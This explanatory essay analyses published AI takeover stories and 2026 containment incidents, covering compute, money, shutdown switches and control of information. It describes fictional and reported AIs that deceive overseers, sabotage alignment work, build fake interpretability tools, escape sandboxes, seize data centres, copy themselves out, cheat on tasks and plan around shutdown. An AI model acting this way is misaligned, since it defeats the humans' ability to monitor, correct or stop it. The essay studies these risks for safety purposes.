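# What published AI takeover stories assume about economic, industrial and military integration

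## The stories and the three kinds of integration

An AI takeover is a lasting loss of human control over the future to AI systems. It can happen with or without violence, and in some accounts nobody could identify the day it happened, even afterwards. The stories usually start with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse.

Misalignment need not involve malice. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a long scenario about the near future, gives the example of Agent-4, a fictional AI that does AI research. Its makers have given it written instructions on how to behave, including to be honest. But its training mostly rewards success at hard tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance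 AI research, and it treats the rest of its instructions roughly as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations.

Milder cases have already occurred outside fiction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Those agents acted against their developers' intentions, but they did not take control of the future from humans.

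No one has observed an AI takeover, so much of the discussion relies on stories. Five well-known ones appeared between 2019 and 2025. They differ in how much of the world's work people had already handed to AI when they lost control. They are also different kinds of text. One is full of jokes, and another is a forecast that its authors have been checking against events since it was published.

### Five accounts of losing control

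The earliest story is *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019 by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He describes two processes, without dating either, and rejects the stock image of a malicious machine that surprises its makers. In the first process, which he calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning becomes very good at hitting targets that people can measure, such as profits, reported crime or stated satisfaction. Companies, police forces and legislatures rely on it more and more. For a while people notice when a measure drifts away from its purpose, and they fix it. Then the fixes become too hard for human reasoning, and people leave those to trained systems as well.

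His other process ends suddenly. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence for its own sake has a reason to perform well. Such systems make themselves useful until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. Christiano also allows for a version without widespread destruction, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

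He offers all this as "a more realistic picture" and argues that he expects events to follow its outline, though not its details, since he thinks any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. The picture assumes fairly broad deployment of AI, which he thinks becomes less likely the faster AI improves. If progress is fast enough, he expects something closer to the caricature, with the same problems playing out inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

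*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, April 2021) describes how AI spreads through the economy. (Outer alignment is the problem of training an AI on an objective that people really want.) Machine learning starts to run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Automated funds finance new plants on the strength of automated audits, and defence contractors use AI to design drones. Soon nobody can judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so people judge by results. In early scandals, a financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme and a factory colludes with its auditors. People respond sensibly, with more sensors, audits of the auditors and penalties for anything that later turns out to be fraud. This works for a long time, but it also trains the whole system to ensure that no trouble ever gets reported, and by then AI systems build and maintain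 the sensors. In the end, machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, fill the training data with permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who would intervene.

Christiano deliberately made alignment somewhat harder in this story than he expects, society more competent, and the outcome worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those three axes. If the axes were independent, the chance of a future that far out on all three would be 0.1 to 0.8 per cent. They are surely not independent, since hard alignment and bad outcomes go together, but the story is still well away from his central guess. He doubted that society would be even this competent and unified, and he thought a likely alternative was a mess in which AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft while civilisation breaks down. He guessed that it would take 3 to 30 years to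 go from a "kind-of-weird world" to runaway change. The story uses the three-year end of that range, which felt a bit fast to him.

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by Gwern Branwen, has hardly any of that build-up. Its chapters run from "1 Second" to "1 Century" after an opening set in "A.D. 20XX". A researcher at MoogleBook, an invented technology company, starts a training run and goes out drinking. During the night the model works out that it is an AI in training. Having read an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, it begins to suspect that it is Clippy and acts accordingly. It breaks into a badly written website and copies itself out. Over a weekend it drains a cryptocurrency through a flaw in the code, spends the proceeds on rented cloud computers, and finds a Linux bug that gives it access to about a billion usable devices. On Monday it sets security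 researchers against one another on social media, while hijacked drones wreck a national laboratory whose own AI has just raised the alarm. Large parts of the internet shut down on Thursday, too late to stop it. A much stronger Clippy then uses nanomachines to dispose of humanity. By the one-month mark, the remaining missiles are launching and Clippy is turning its attention to space.

Branwen labels the piece a fictional short story and hopes it "may help stretch your imagination". Branwen limits it to the kinds of neural network and the effects of scale that researchers already knew about. But its numbers, such as the "approximately 14 squillion" devices that the Linux bug affects, are no basis for estimating probabilities.

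Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) tells a similarly violent story with more people in it. A company named OpenEye trains an AI, U3, on endless programming and mathematics problems, and by October 2025 U3 writes almost all of the company's code. It reasons in strings of numbers that its makers cannot read, and its goals drift unseen. In March 2026 it plants malware that gives it command of OpenEye's data centres and control over what the safety researchers see. It secretly passes a copy of itself to an Israeli informant. Within months copies run in Israeli, Chinese and Russian data centres, and one escapes from a Russian server onto the open internet, where it earns money through remote jobs, trading and scams. Biotech companies that U3 secretly runs develop mirror life, microbes built from mirror-image molecules to which no animal has immunity. U3 forges intelligence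 to persuade the CIA that China will invade Taiwan and to persuade China's leaders that the United States is about to strike their AI supply chains, then starts the war with a faked order to an American warship. Once both sides have spent most of their long-range missiles, U3 releases its pathogens and calls chosen survivors to hidden industrial bases. By January 2027 three per cent of humanity is alive, and U3 eventually keeps these survivors under glass domes.

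Clymer's month-by-month dates for the war and the pathogens contradict each other, though the order of events is clear. This is a small flaw, since Clymer does not claim precision. He works on AI safety and calls the story "my worst nightmare" and "not a prediction". He does not expect AI progress to be this fast or this hard to control, but he finds the story "disturbingly plausible". Halfway through, he says that he is 22, has not studied biology seriously since high school, and is probably "wildly off" about what such an AI would do.

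*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has two endings, and AI takes over in the "race" ending. The fictional company OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, outperforms the best human researchers, and weaker AIs find signs that it is sabotaging alignment work. In October a joint committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. By December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders consult Agent-5 directly. In 2028 it gains almost complete autonomy, reaches the general public, enters the armed forces and directs a fast-growing robot economy. In 2029 it and its Chinese counterpart arrange a sham peace, under which a joint AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Most people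 live on a luxurious basic income and believe things have turned out well. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors.

*AI 2027* makes the largest claim for itself of the five texts. Its foreword calls the scenario a "best guess" and gives the goal as "predictive accuracy". The authors wrote a first draft period by period without aiming at a particular ending, then discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Lawfare podcast that, of many possible futures, this was the one that seemed most likely to the team, and that they would obviously be wrong in a number of ways.

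The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach general human level, but the years by which they gave it even odds were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives those years as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland when the scenario was published. By January 2026, their even-odds dates had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one.

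The team has since moved its dates earlier again. In August 2026 its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It also noted that the scenario has China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which did not appear to have happened. Then METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down.

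This checking covers the first half of *AI 2027*, about the speed of AI research and the state of the industry. It cannot yet cover the committee vote, the weapons or the robots. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than what comes after.

### The point of no return and the open attack

In most of these stories, people lose control well before the AI openly attacks them. The point of no return is the moment after which people could no longer regain control, whether or not they know it. The open attack, when the AI visibly acts against people, may come much later or never. Of the stories in which both events can be dated, *AI 2027* has the longest gap, about two and a half years. During that time a superintelligent AI runs more and more of the world, and most people are pleased with it.

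| Text | Point of no return | Open attack |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, *What failure looks like* | No agreed moment; at the latest, when society could not survive many automated systems failing together | A cascade of failures during some crisis, or none at all |
| Christiano, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Undated; people can still shut everything down early on, and later cannot | Machines disable the sensors and stop or kill people, and no report shows it |
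| Branwen | Probably the first Sunday, with copies on about a billion devices | Drone strike on the Monday, nanomachines later |
| Clymer | Early 2026, with U3 in command of data centres and loose on the internet | Release of pathogens, after the war between the United States and China |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Probably the end of December 2027 | Mid-2030 |

"Visibly" here means that people can see the harm, so an attack is open even if they blame someone else for it. In Branwen's story, the firefighters and soldiers who respond to the drone strike think it is environmental terrorism. In Clymer's, broadcasters recognise an engineered bioweapon at once, but U3 does not reveal itself to heads of state until a fifth of the world's population is dead.

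Neither term fits Christiano's whimper well. There may never be a point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Educated people continue to disagree sincerely about whether the world is getting better, because for a while people really are getting richer. This kind of takeover has no date, but it ends with human values as one weak force among many.

### Economic, industrial and military integration

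Integration means how far people have put AI in charge of real activities before they lose control. The three kinds, economic, industrial and military, need not advance together.

Economic integration means AI doing paid work, handling money, running firms and advising decision-makers. Clymer's story has a lot of it by spring 2026. OpenEye sells an assistant, Nova, that can replace nearly any office worker, and big technology companies let AI agents run start-ups under the loose supervision of one or two employees.

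Industrial integration means that AI designs, builds and runs factories, robots, power plants and supply chains. The fullest example is Christiano's 2021 story, in which automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories, and people who take one apart cannot tell what the parts are for.

Military integration means that AI plans for, commands or operates armed forces and weapons. In *AI 2027* this happens in 2028, when American commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment.

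Each kind of integration is a matter of degree, from an army that uses AI to sort intelligence reports to one that cannot fight without it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra describes the far end, where governments and militaries "may fully depend on these systems", which would make it possible for AI to seize hard power. Steckler (2026) quotes her in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* but disagrees, because he thinks a rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force. The distinction between using AI and depending on it holds whether or not he is right. Christiano's 2021 story shows how use can become dependence. Its governments could still scrap the automated factories for a while, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, so none does.

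One activity can also fall under more than one heading. An AI that lends money to a drone maker, runs its assembly line and then flies the drones is integrated economically, industrially and militarily, and each role gives it quite different powers. When it flies the drones it already controls a weapon, but as a lender it can be outvoted or go bankrupt.

*AI 2027* appears to have the most integration of these stories, with AI running the factories, the armies and the peace talks by 2029, but most of the industrial and military integration comes after people have probably lost control. The scenario gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping it. At that date, Agent-5 dominates OpenBrain's research and is fast becoming the favourite adviser of senior officials, and AI does about a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. The special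 zones full of robots have not opened, and the large deployment in the armed forces is still to come. This later integration helps explain how the AI can do without people when it kills everyone in 2030, but it explains much less about how people lost control.

### Granted access, seized access and mere digitisation

An AI can control a resource through granted access, which people knowingly gave it, or seized access, which it took by hacking, theft, fraud or force. Integration consists of granted access, so in a story with little integration, the AI has to get its resources by seizure.

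*AI 2027* is mostly a story of granting. In its accompanying summary, humans "voluntarily give autonomy to seemingly aligned AIs". People are badly deceived about what Agent-5 wants, but they know they are giving it factories and weapons. This still counts as granting because "knowingly" refers to handing over the resource. Agent-5 does cheat to a limited extent. For example, it builds backdoors into the copies that handle classified material, and it may blackmail a stubborn official when it is very sure that nobody will find out.

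Clymer's U3 starts with granted access, since OpenEye runs it on the company's own machines and lets it read every log to look for security holes. Using malware to take full command of those machines is seizure, and so is faking a voice on the line to the warship. The biotech companies are harder to classify because they have legal papers, a real board and real employees, and people appear to have agreed to everything. They count as fraud because few of those people would guess that the chief executive on the video call is an AI. U3 takes this route because, in Clymer's words, it "cannot wait for heads of state to deploy U3 into their militaries".

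In Christiano's 2021 story, people spend years handing one activity after another to machines, each time for a decent reason. By the end, the only things left for the machines to seize are the instruments that would have shown people what was going on. Most hacking plots run in the opposite order, with the seizure first.

Integration is also easy to confuse with digitisation, which means only that an activity runs on computers and networks, whoever makes the decisions. Branwen's story shows the difference. People give the model that becomes Clippy only one training run on one cluster of chips, with live access to the web because stale websites make poor training material. It gets everything else by theft or fraud. Nobody has put an AI in charge of drones or bank accounts, but the theft is possible because almost everything is online. Cloud companies open large accounts after a video call,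 because business has been remote for years. Household gadgets run unpatched Linux, and drones have Wi-Fi and take instructions through cloud services. Clippy reaches a secret supercomputer through its owners' air-conditioning repairman and a dairy-herd management service.

The most powerful AI in that world is in the national laboratory and has hardly any freedom to act. Its designers split it into small parts and routed its reasoning through human auditors, who ensure its safety but also slow it down. It detects Clippy within days and recommends pressing the red button. The middle managers who read the recommendation lack the authority to act on it, so they rerun the analysis to make sure, and the drones arrive before it finishes.

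## Computing power and the money to pay for it

An AI model is a large file that does nothing until it runs on chips. With more chips, it can run more copies of itself or think faster. A misaligned AI therefore first needs access to somebody's hardware, and it needs that hardware to stay on. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* and U3 in Clymer's story get nearly all their computing power from the companies that built them. Branwen's Clippy leaves its developer's machines with one copy of itself and no money, and has to acquire more computing power and money over a weekend.

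### On the developer's machines

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has as much computing power by late 2025 as 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The company has spent $100 billion on its data centres, which draw two gigawatts, and it is building enough to at least double the total during 2026. Investors and customers pay for this. By November 2027, OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of Agent-5.

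Agent-5 therefore never has to earn or steal anything to keep running. It only has to prevent people from deciding to turn it off, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe fairly exactly when people lose that option. In November 2027 the AI has not taken over the data centres. It could show the staff faked code, but the risk of getting caught is too high, so the staff still read real code, which they cannot understand. In December people could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. By mid-2028 Agent-5 completely controls OpenBrain's computing power and has subverted the monitoring. It still asks permission for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always give it.

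Agent-5 is also cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so a nervous manager who went back to an older model would pay more and get worse work.

U3 also starts as its developer's most valuable employee, but it takes control of the machines much earlier and in secret. In Clymer's story, U3 estimates that OpenEye would need nearly six months of human labour to clean its systems if it discovered the breach. OpenEye's closest American rivals are four months behind, so it would lose its lead if it did the full clean-up. U3 has also planted false evidence that an outside attacker tampered with it, and it is ready to plead guilty and offer its help. The six-month figure is fictional and not based on any calculation. But the argument holds as long as the repair takes longer than the company's lead, and companies that count their lead in months could easily be in that position.

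The copies in Israeli, Chinese and Russian data centres make a shutdown even harder. Each of those governments thinks it has stolen a strategic asset. None of them has authority over the others' machines, and none would want to be the first to turn off its copy.

### What $50 million an hour would buy

An AI running outside its developer's buildings has to pay for computing power. Clippy spends $50 million an hour on cloud computing. U3's escaped copies put together the equivalent of 10,000 H100s over a few months, then stop growing to avoid attention. To compare the two, suppose an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, and a buyer in a great hurry might have to pay $10.

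| Assumed price per chip-hour | Chips that $50 million an hour rents | Cost of 10,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 25 million | $175 million |
| $3 | 17 million | $263 million |
| $10 | 5 million | $876 million |

At the ordinary prices, Clippy rents 17 to 25 million chips, or seven to ten times what OpenBrain has in late 2025. Even at $10 an hour per chip, it would rent twice OpenBrain's stock. OpenBrain's 2.5 million chips draw two gigawatts, or about 800 watts each. At that rate, Clippy's chips would need 13 to 20 gigawatts, while Kokotajlo and colleagues have the whole United States adding a little over 5 gigawatts of AI power in 2025. Clippy also has to find all these chips on a Saturday, from whatever cloud companies and resellers have idle.

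Branwen sets the story in "20XX", so chips may be far more plentiful by then. In a world like that of late 2026, though, Clippy would run out of chips to rent long before it ran out of money.

The sums in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* are roughly consistent. Clippy picks a cryptocurrency worth a few billion dollars, secretly creates more than 20 per cent extra, and sells the new coins. If the currency is worth $3 billion, a fifth of it is worth $600 million before the sale lowers the price, which fits the "several hundred million" that Branwen gives Clippy. That money rents chips for six to ten hours, and a second theft of half a billion dollars pays for ten more. Clippy only needs to rent chips until it finds a flaw that lets it use other people's machines for free.

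The plot does not require Clippy to spend $50 million an hour, which Branwen calls more than it needs. At one hundredth of that rate, Clippy would rent about 170,000 to 250,000 chips, and $300 million would last 25 days. That purchase is more believable, but people would have more time to notice it.

U3's clusters are tiny next to OpenBrain's. Ten thousand H100s are 0.4 per cent of OpenBrain's stock in late 2025 and would draw about eight megawatts, spread over several sites. If U3 had to cover the whole rent with remote jobs at $50,000 a year, it would need 3,500 to 5,300 of them, which is a lot but not implausible for software that can copy itself.

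Clymer does not discuss how U3 would keep earning wages after the release of Nova, OpenEye's assistant in the same story, which costs a hundredth as much as most remote staff. Once employers can buy Nova, they have little reason to pay $50,000 for the same work, and U3's wages should collapse. U3 would have to earn its money before Nova arrives, or live on trading and fraud. On the other hand, in a world full of AI agents that run start-ups, U3 would attract less notice when it opened accounts and rented machines.

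Thieves have stolen more money than either AI needs. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. That money would cover Clippy's spending at its full rate for 30 hours, or pay for U3's 10,000 chips for roughly six to nine years.

But the FBI attributed the theft to a state, not an AI. The thieves also broke into a developer's computer at Safe, the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, more than two weeks before they took the money. Clippy needs one night for its theft. By Saturday, Clippy has also turned the stolen coins into payments that a cloud company accepts, even though traders and investigators are already looking for the coins. Bybit's loss makes the size of Clippy's theft believable but gives much less support to its speed.

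### Why scattered machines are better at searching than at training

Clippy's rented chips are spread across many companies' buildings with poor connections between them, which greatly affects what Clippy can do with the chips.

When many machines train one model together, each uses its own share of the data to work out how the model's internal numbers should change. The machines then pool those changes, and in the standard method none can take the next step until it has the pooled result. A large training run repeats this many thousands of times, so fast chips connected by slow lines spend most of their time waiting. OpenBrain avoids this problem with billions of dollars' worth of fibre between its campuses, which lets them work almost as if they were next door.

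Clippy has no such fibre, and its file is 50 terabytes, which takes more than four and a half days to send once at one gigabit per second. It can make versions of itself one hundredth the size, but even 500 gigabytes takes about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second, a decent home connection. This is consistent with *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, where each worldwide exchange of updates takes several hours. Clippy has the machines learn from billions of examples between exchanges, which reduces communication but means each machine works for longer from an out-of-date model.

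Searching needs far less communication between machines. When looking for a bug in a big program, each machine can work alone on a different part of the code for hours and send back a few lines when it finds something. In planning, each machine can likewise explore a different sequence of moves. The machines exchange so little data that slow connections hardly matter.

Each extra chip helps Clippy less than the one before if finding software bugs behaves like chess, though nobody knows whether it does. Branwen assumes that ten times the computing power is worth about 200 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Under the Elo formula, the expected score of a player who is *d* points ahead is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 200 points therefore gives an expected score of about 76 per cent against a formerly equal opponent. A hundred times the computing power gives 400 points and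 91 per cent, and ten thousand times gives 800 points and 99 per cent.

Clippy first uses its hardware to search, which is realistic. Later it trains a much larger successor on hijacked machines. Branwen concedes that even the largest botnet (a network of hijacked computers) would need an exceedingly long time to do this by ordinary methods, and that people would shut it down long before it finished. Branwen therefore has Clippy discover a new training method that cuts the time from decades to days. A reader who doubts that discovery has no reason to believe in the successor, which is the one that kills everybody, even if they accept the first Clippy's thefts.

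Clymer's story doesn't need such a discovery because U3 divides its work. The rented clusters, with their 10,000 H100s, handle trading and conversations with people, which need good connections to the outside world. Work that can wait runs in the data centres of U3's developer, OpenEye, where U3 has far more chips. Most of U3's computing therefore still runs on OpenEye's electricity.

### Copying itself and finding the flaws

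The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to measure how close real models were to operating on their own. Its *RepliBench* (April 2025) has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover getting money and computing power, copying a model's file out, starting it up elsewhere and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when only the hardest versions were counted. The models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread by themselves. They struggled with identity checks, which Clippy passes with a synthetic face on a video call, and with setups that had to keep running. By December 2025 the institute was reporting success rates of about 60 per cent on its self-replication tests, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

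An escape requires an AI to complete a whole chain of tasks, so a score of 60 per cent on separate tasks does not mean a 60 per cent chance of escape. If each of five steps had an independent 60 per cent chance of working, all five would work about 8 per cent of the time. An AI that can retry a failed step without raising the alarm would do better.

Accidents at the AI companies are now better evidence, because nobody had planted a way out for the models to find. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An unreleased research model did most of this, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Agents that were supposed to work separately used an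 internal software service as a message board. On 4 July the service became unstable and stopped. OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day and later called it a "warning shot".

Other cases from the same summer were smaller. OpenAI confirmed that agents had used developer keys they found online to access Census Bureau data, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Another model published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical proof. Models at Anthropic also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. They did not have to escape, because someone had accidentally given them internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

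The agents in these accidents used methods similar to U3's, but perhaps for different reasons. At least in the smaller cases, they were mostly trying to get something they needed for their current task, such as data or a finished proof. Clippy and U3 seek computing power in order to survive and grow, and they plan accordingly. The accidents are good evidence that an AI can escape, but weaker evidence that it would then secure its own computing power to keep running.

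Clippy's largest gain comes from a single unknown flaw in Linux. It is no longer far-fetched for an AI to find one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, has a top level named Critical. In hacking, a model reaches that level roughly when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. In August 2026 the company warned that its next model, Astra, might reach Critical.

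The billion machines are less plausible than the bug. Branwen has Clippy pick out devices with enough computing power, such as those with separate graphics chips, and notes that manufacturers make more than 100 million of these a year. A billion would be up to ten years' production, all still working, online and open to a Linux bug. But most home computers with such chips run Windows, and most gadgets that run Linux have very little computing power. Clippy also puts its reduced copies on ordinary smartphones. At one hundredth of 50 terabytes, each copy would take up 500 gigabytes, many times a phone's working memory. Clippy could still hijack a great many machines that would be useful for hiding and searching, but they would not amount to a billion-chip supercomputer.

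### Who could switch it off

As long as an AI runs mainly on its developer's machines, the developer can stop it if the developer notices in time and wants to. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI tested whether it met both conditions.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest model for two weeks, and it set new rules for emergencies. Under these rules, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run at once.

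An agent in training soon broke the rules. On 20 September, while working on a research question, it found a gap in the network filtering and sent the question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

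OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and its expectation that it will have to pause again. On 28 September, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run.

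OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the new arrangements. Frontier training now takes place without an internet connection, behind several layers of isolation. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break through those layers so that staff can fix any weaknesses. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published the same month, explains the new off switch, a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. The models also stop if Control Room itself breaks down.

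Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that by 2028 Agent-5 thinks at about 200 times human speed. At that speed, 35 seconds would allow nearly two hours of thought, and the two and a half hours in September would have allowed about three weeks. OpenAI's improvement is large in both human time and Agent-5's, but an AI like Agent-5 would still have time to react to a shutdown it saw coming.

A fast switch would have helped OpenBrain very little, because nobody there decides to use one. Control Room needs somebody to give the order, and that person needs a reason. OpenAI gets many of its reasons from models' written reasoning, and prefers models that state bad intentions because they are easier to monitor. Fortune notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. U3 reasons in strings of numbers and controls the results of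 the experiments meant to decode them. It also has malware in the machines, below the level at which a stop order would have to work.

The isolation also ends before the model reaches customers. 日本時事新聞 describes a middle stage in which OpenAI's staff use a new model for everyday work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in danger. A model must first pass tests of its alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it, and OpenAI continues to monitor all its reasoning afterwards. But at this stage the company depends more on the model's good behaviour, and says it cannot yet rely on that alone to prevent harm during research. Agent-5 makes most of its progress at the same stage, inside OpenBrain, before the public has used it.

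OpenAI has rivals and still paused, which counts against one assumption in *AI 2027*, that a leading company with rivals close behind will keep going whatever its safety staff report. But OpenAI had clear evidence of misbehaviour, and it stopped the September work for only 11 days. In the scenario, Agent-5 makes sure its overseers never see such evidence. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot, Condon reports. Trump had agreed with Xi Jinping that same week to share information on the dangers of AI, so he was not simply ignoring them. Still, a company that wanted to stop for a year would have had little reason to expect the government to make its competitors stop too.

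In Christiano's stories, the computing power belongs to thousands of owners across an automated economy rather than to a single company. They bought it for ordinary commercial reasons and pay for it out of their profits. No AI has to steal chips or hide copies of itself. By the time of the sudden breakdown in *What failure looks like*, turning the systems off would stop much of what keeps people alive, and nobody could accept that even if everyone agreed on the danger.

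Branwen's story contains a small version of the same problem. When people shut down large parts of the internet on the Thursday, the shutdown mostly affects the companies that obey the order. A worldwide recession follows immediately, while Clippy keeps running on many separate networks. OpenAI's September pause, which worked, delayed research at one company.

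## Advice, trust and control of what people know

Whoever can order an AI stopped decides based on reports, test results and advice. A misaligned AI that supplies most of these can stay in power without interfering with the off switch or having any legal authority. A minister's adviser also has no authority to sign anything, but chooses which options and supporting facts the minister sees. Ministers protect themselves by asking a second adviser or waiting to see how things turn out. A second adviser doesn't help if both advisers have the same aims, and waiting doesn't help if the adviser also reports the results.

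The stories differ in how many people must rely on AI in this way. In *AI 2027*, it is a committee of ten and then the top officials of one government, while in Christiano's stories it is most of society. In Clymer's and Branwen's stories, the AI mostly needs only to send false messages in the names of real or invented people.

### How Agent-5 wins over its overseers

Before Agent-5 exists, OpenBrain's staff have already lost most of their ability to check the AI's work. The company has about ten alignment researchers inside the project. When asked to explain its research, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity.

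Agent-5 starts work in November 2027 with access to OpenBrain's emails and Slack messages. It knows what evidence would make the joint Oversight Committee stop the project, and it makes sure none appears. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-5 builds an interpretability tool, a program for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives correct answers in every test case, then falsely reports that the real model's thoughts are harmless. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist. The monitoring system is no help, because Agent-5 designed much of it and the monitoring AIs are either obsolete or working with Agent-5.

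Agent-5 also offers the committee things it wants, including better power plants, profitable products, lobbying for OpenBrain in Washington and untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee gives it more autonomy in all these areas but leaves the monitoring in place. China's leader, frightened by his own researchers' arguments that AI is misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour talks, but the President sides with OpenBrain and the race goes on.

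In December the most powerful politicians and commanders get access to Agent-5, which appears on video calls as a charming avatar. Almost everyone who can talk to it does so for hours every day. It trades favours by telling one politician what a certain senator wants and suggesting that they work together. It arguably plays down the case for anything that would harm its own interests. Some officials refuse to use it, but their colleagues call them luddites or dinosaurs and rivals who take its advice outperform them, so even officials who distrust it have a reason to consult it.

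*AI 2027* puts people's last plausible chance of keeping control in this same month, before the special economic zones and their robots exist. Agent-5 has been at work for only a month or two and needs a few more months to become a trusted adviser to most senior officials. People could probably still turn it off, but they have no reason to, and it is getting harder for them to find one. The date is only approximate, because people might still have acted if hard proof of Agent-5's disloyalty had somehow surfaced in January.

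The scenario's other ending shows how they could have obtained such proof. In that version, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate older copies of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated to explain, but their lies about the details contradict one another. OpenBrain's leaders then shut Agent-4 down. Police have long used this method, and it requires only enough understanding of neural networks to ask good follow-up questions. However, it works only if the copies cannot coordinate their answers, and in the race ending all the copies of Agent-5 share one memory.

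Kokotajlo and colleagues think their story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and charm as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligent AI could talk anybody into anything. This is reasonable as far as persuasion goes, because the committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. But ordinary persuasion is enough only because the scenario gives Agent-5 such an unusual position. Agent-5 produces the safety evidence about itself and advises the people who would normally check one another, while a lobbyist does not run the safety tests on a client's product and usually faces lobbyists for the other side. Agent-5's fake interpretability tool also requires technical skill that no lobbyist has.

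### Measures, sensors and auditors

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from a difference between two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice has no such measure of success. Machine learning is very good at the first kind of task, so institutions that rely on it get better at hitting measurable proxies for their aims than at achieving the aims themselves. This account does not require any AI to deceive a committee.

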